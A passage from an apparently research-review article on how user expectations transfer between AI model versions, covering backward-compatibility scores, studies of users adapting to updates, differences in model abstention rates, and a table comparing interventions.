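In the example, the compatibility score is 81% (65/80). The researchers also trained two versions of several real prediction models, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The scores may be low partly because the first version had so little data, so updates to a mature system could be less disruptive.

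Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

training loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right.

A higher *λ* makes the new version more compatible. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce performance. The score requires answers that are right or wrong. For choices without a correct answer, a developer could instead report how often the new version makes the same choice as the old one.

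Later work on model updates is mostly conceptual or observational. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users adapt more slowly when they can't see how a model's reasoning has changed, and that some may defer to the new version simply because it is the latest. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their wording varied more in their first GPT-4 sessions than in their last GPT-3.5 sessions, and about as much as a typical new user's. They seem to have started exploring again instead of only repeating old habits, but the logs don't show what they expected GPT-4 to do.

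Public comments show that some users notice when an updated model does not behave as they expected. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found phrases such as "Used to work better" in 499 comments, or 2.2% of those studied, and linked them to periods when models changed. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that users often compared a new version with earlier ones in negative app reviews. People who post complaints are not typical users, and these samples leave out anyone who did not notice a change. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible. That would give users time to learn how the new model behaves before they depend on it.

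### How far models differ

Lessons about one model may be badly wrong for another, even if the same company made both. Of the two older Google models that He and colleagues tested, one gave away 89 of 100 tokens and the other gave away none.

Models can also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines 45 of the rest and gets 5 wrong, so 91% of its answers are correct (50/55). The second declines 20 and gets 30 wrong, so about 63% of its answers are correct (50/80). A user who had learned from the first model that answers are almost always reliable would trust the second far too much.

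### Comparing the interventions

The table compares the main interventions by what researchers tested. None of these trials corrected people's predictions of an AI's behavior in one decision domain and then tested their predictions in another.

| Intervention | Domains tested | Measure | Transfer tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer model cards (Liang and colleagues) | Models on Hugging Face | Downloads | None | Unclear effect |
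| Accuracy figure (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | Lie detection | Switching to the AI's guess | None | Less use of weak AIs |
| Behavior descriptions (Cabrera and colleagues) | Reviews, satellite images, birds | Accuracy of labels | None | Fewer accepted errors with birds |
| Onboarding (Mozannar and colleagues) | Traffic lights, exam questions | Accuracy of answers | New cases | Gain with traffic lights only |
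| Explanations (Hong and Roth) | Yes/no questions | Predictions of answers | New cases | No clear gain |
| Labeled bots with feedback (Jiang and colleagues) | Trust game | Choice of partner | New cases | Growing preference for bots |
| Neutral presentation (Dreyfuss and Raux) | Mathematics | Delegation | New cases | Less overuse |
| AI-literacy workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Science problems | Use of incomplete prompts | New cases | Fewer accepted |
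| Debiasing game (Morewedge and colleagues) | Human judgment | Size of biases | Untaught forms of bias | Smaller biases |
| Note that systems differ (Longoni and colleagues) | Government benefits | Expected errors | Another system | Less spillover |
| Compatible update (Bansal and colleagues) | Sorting objects | Earnings | Updated model | Higher earnings |
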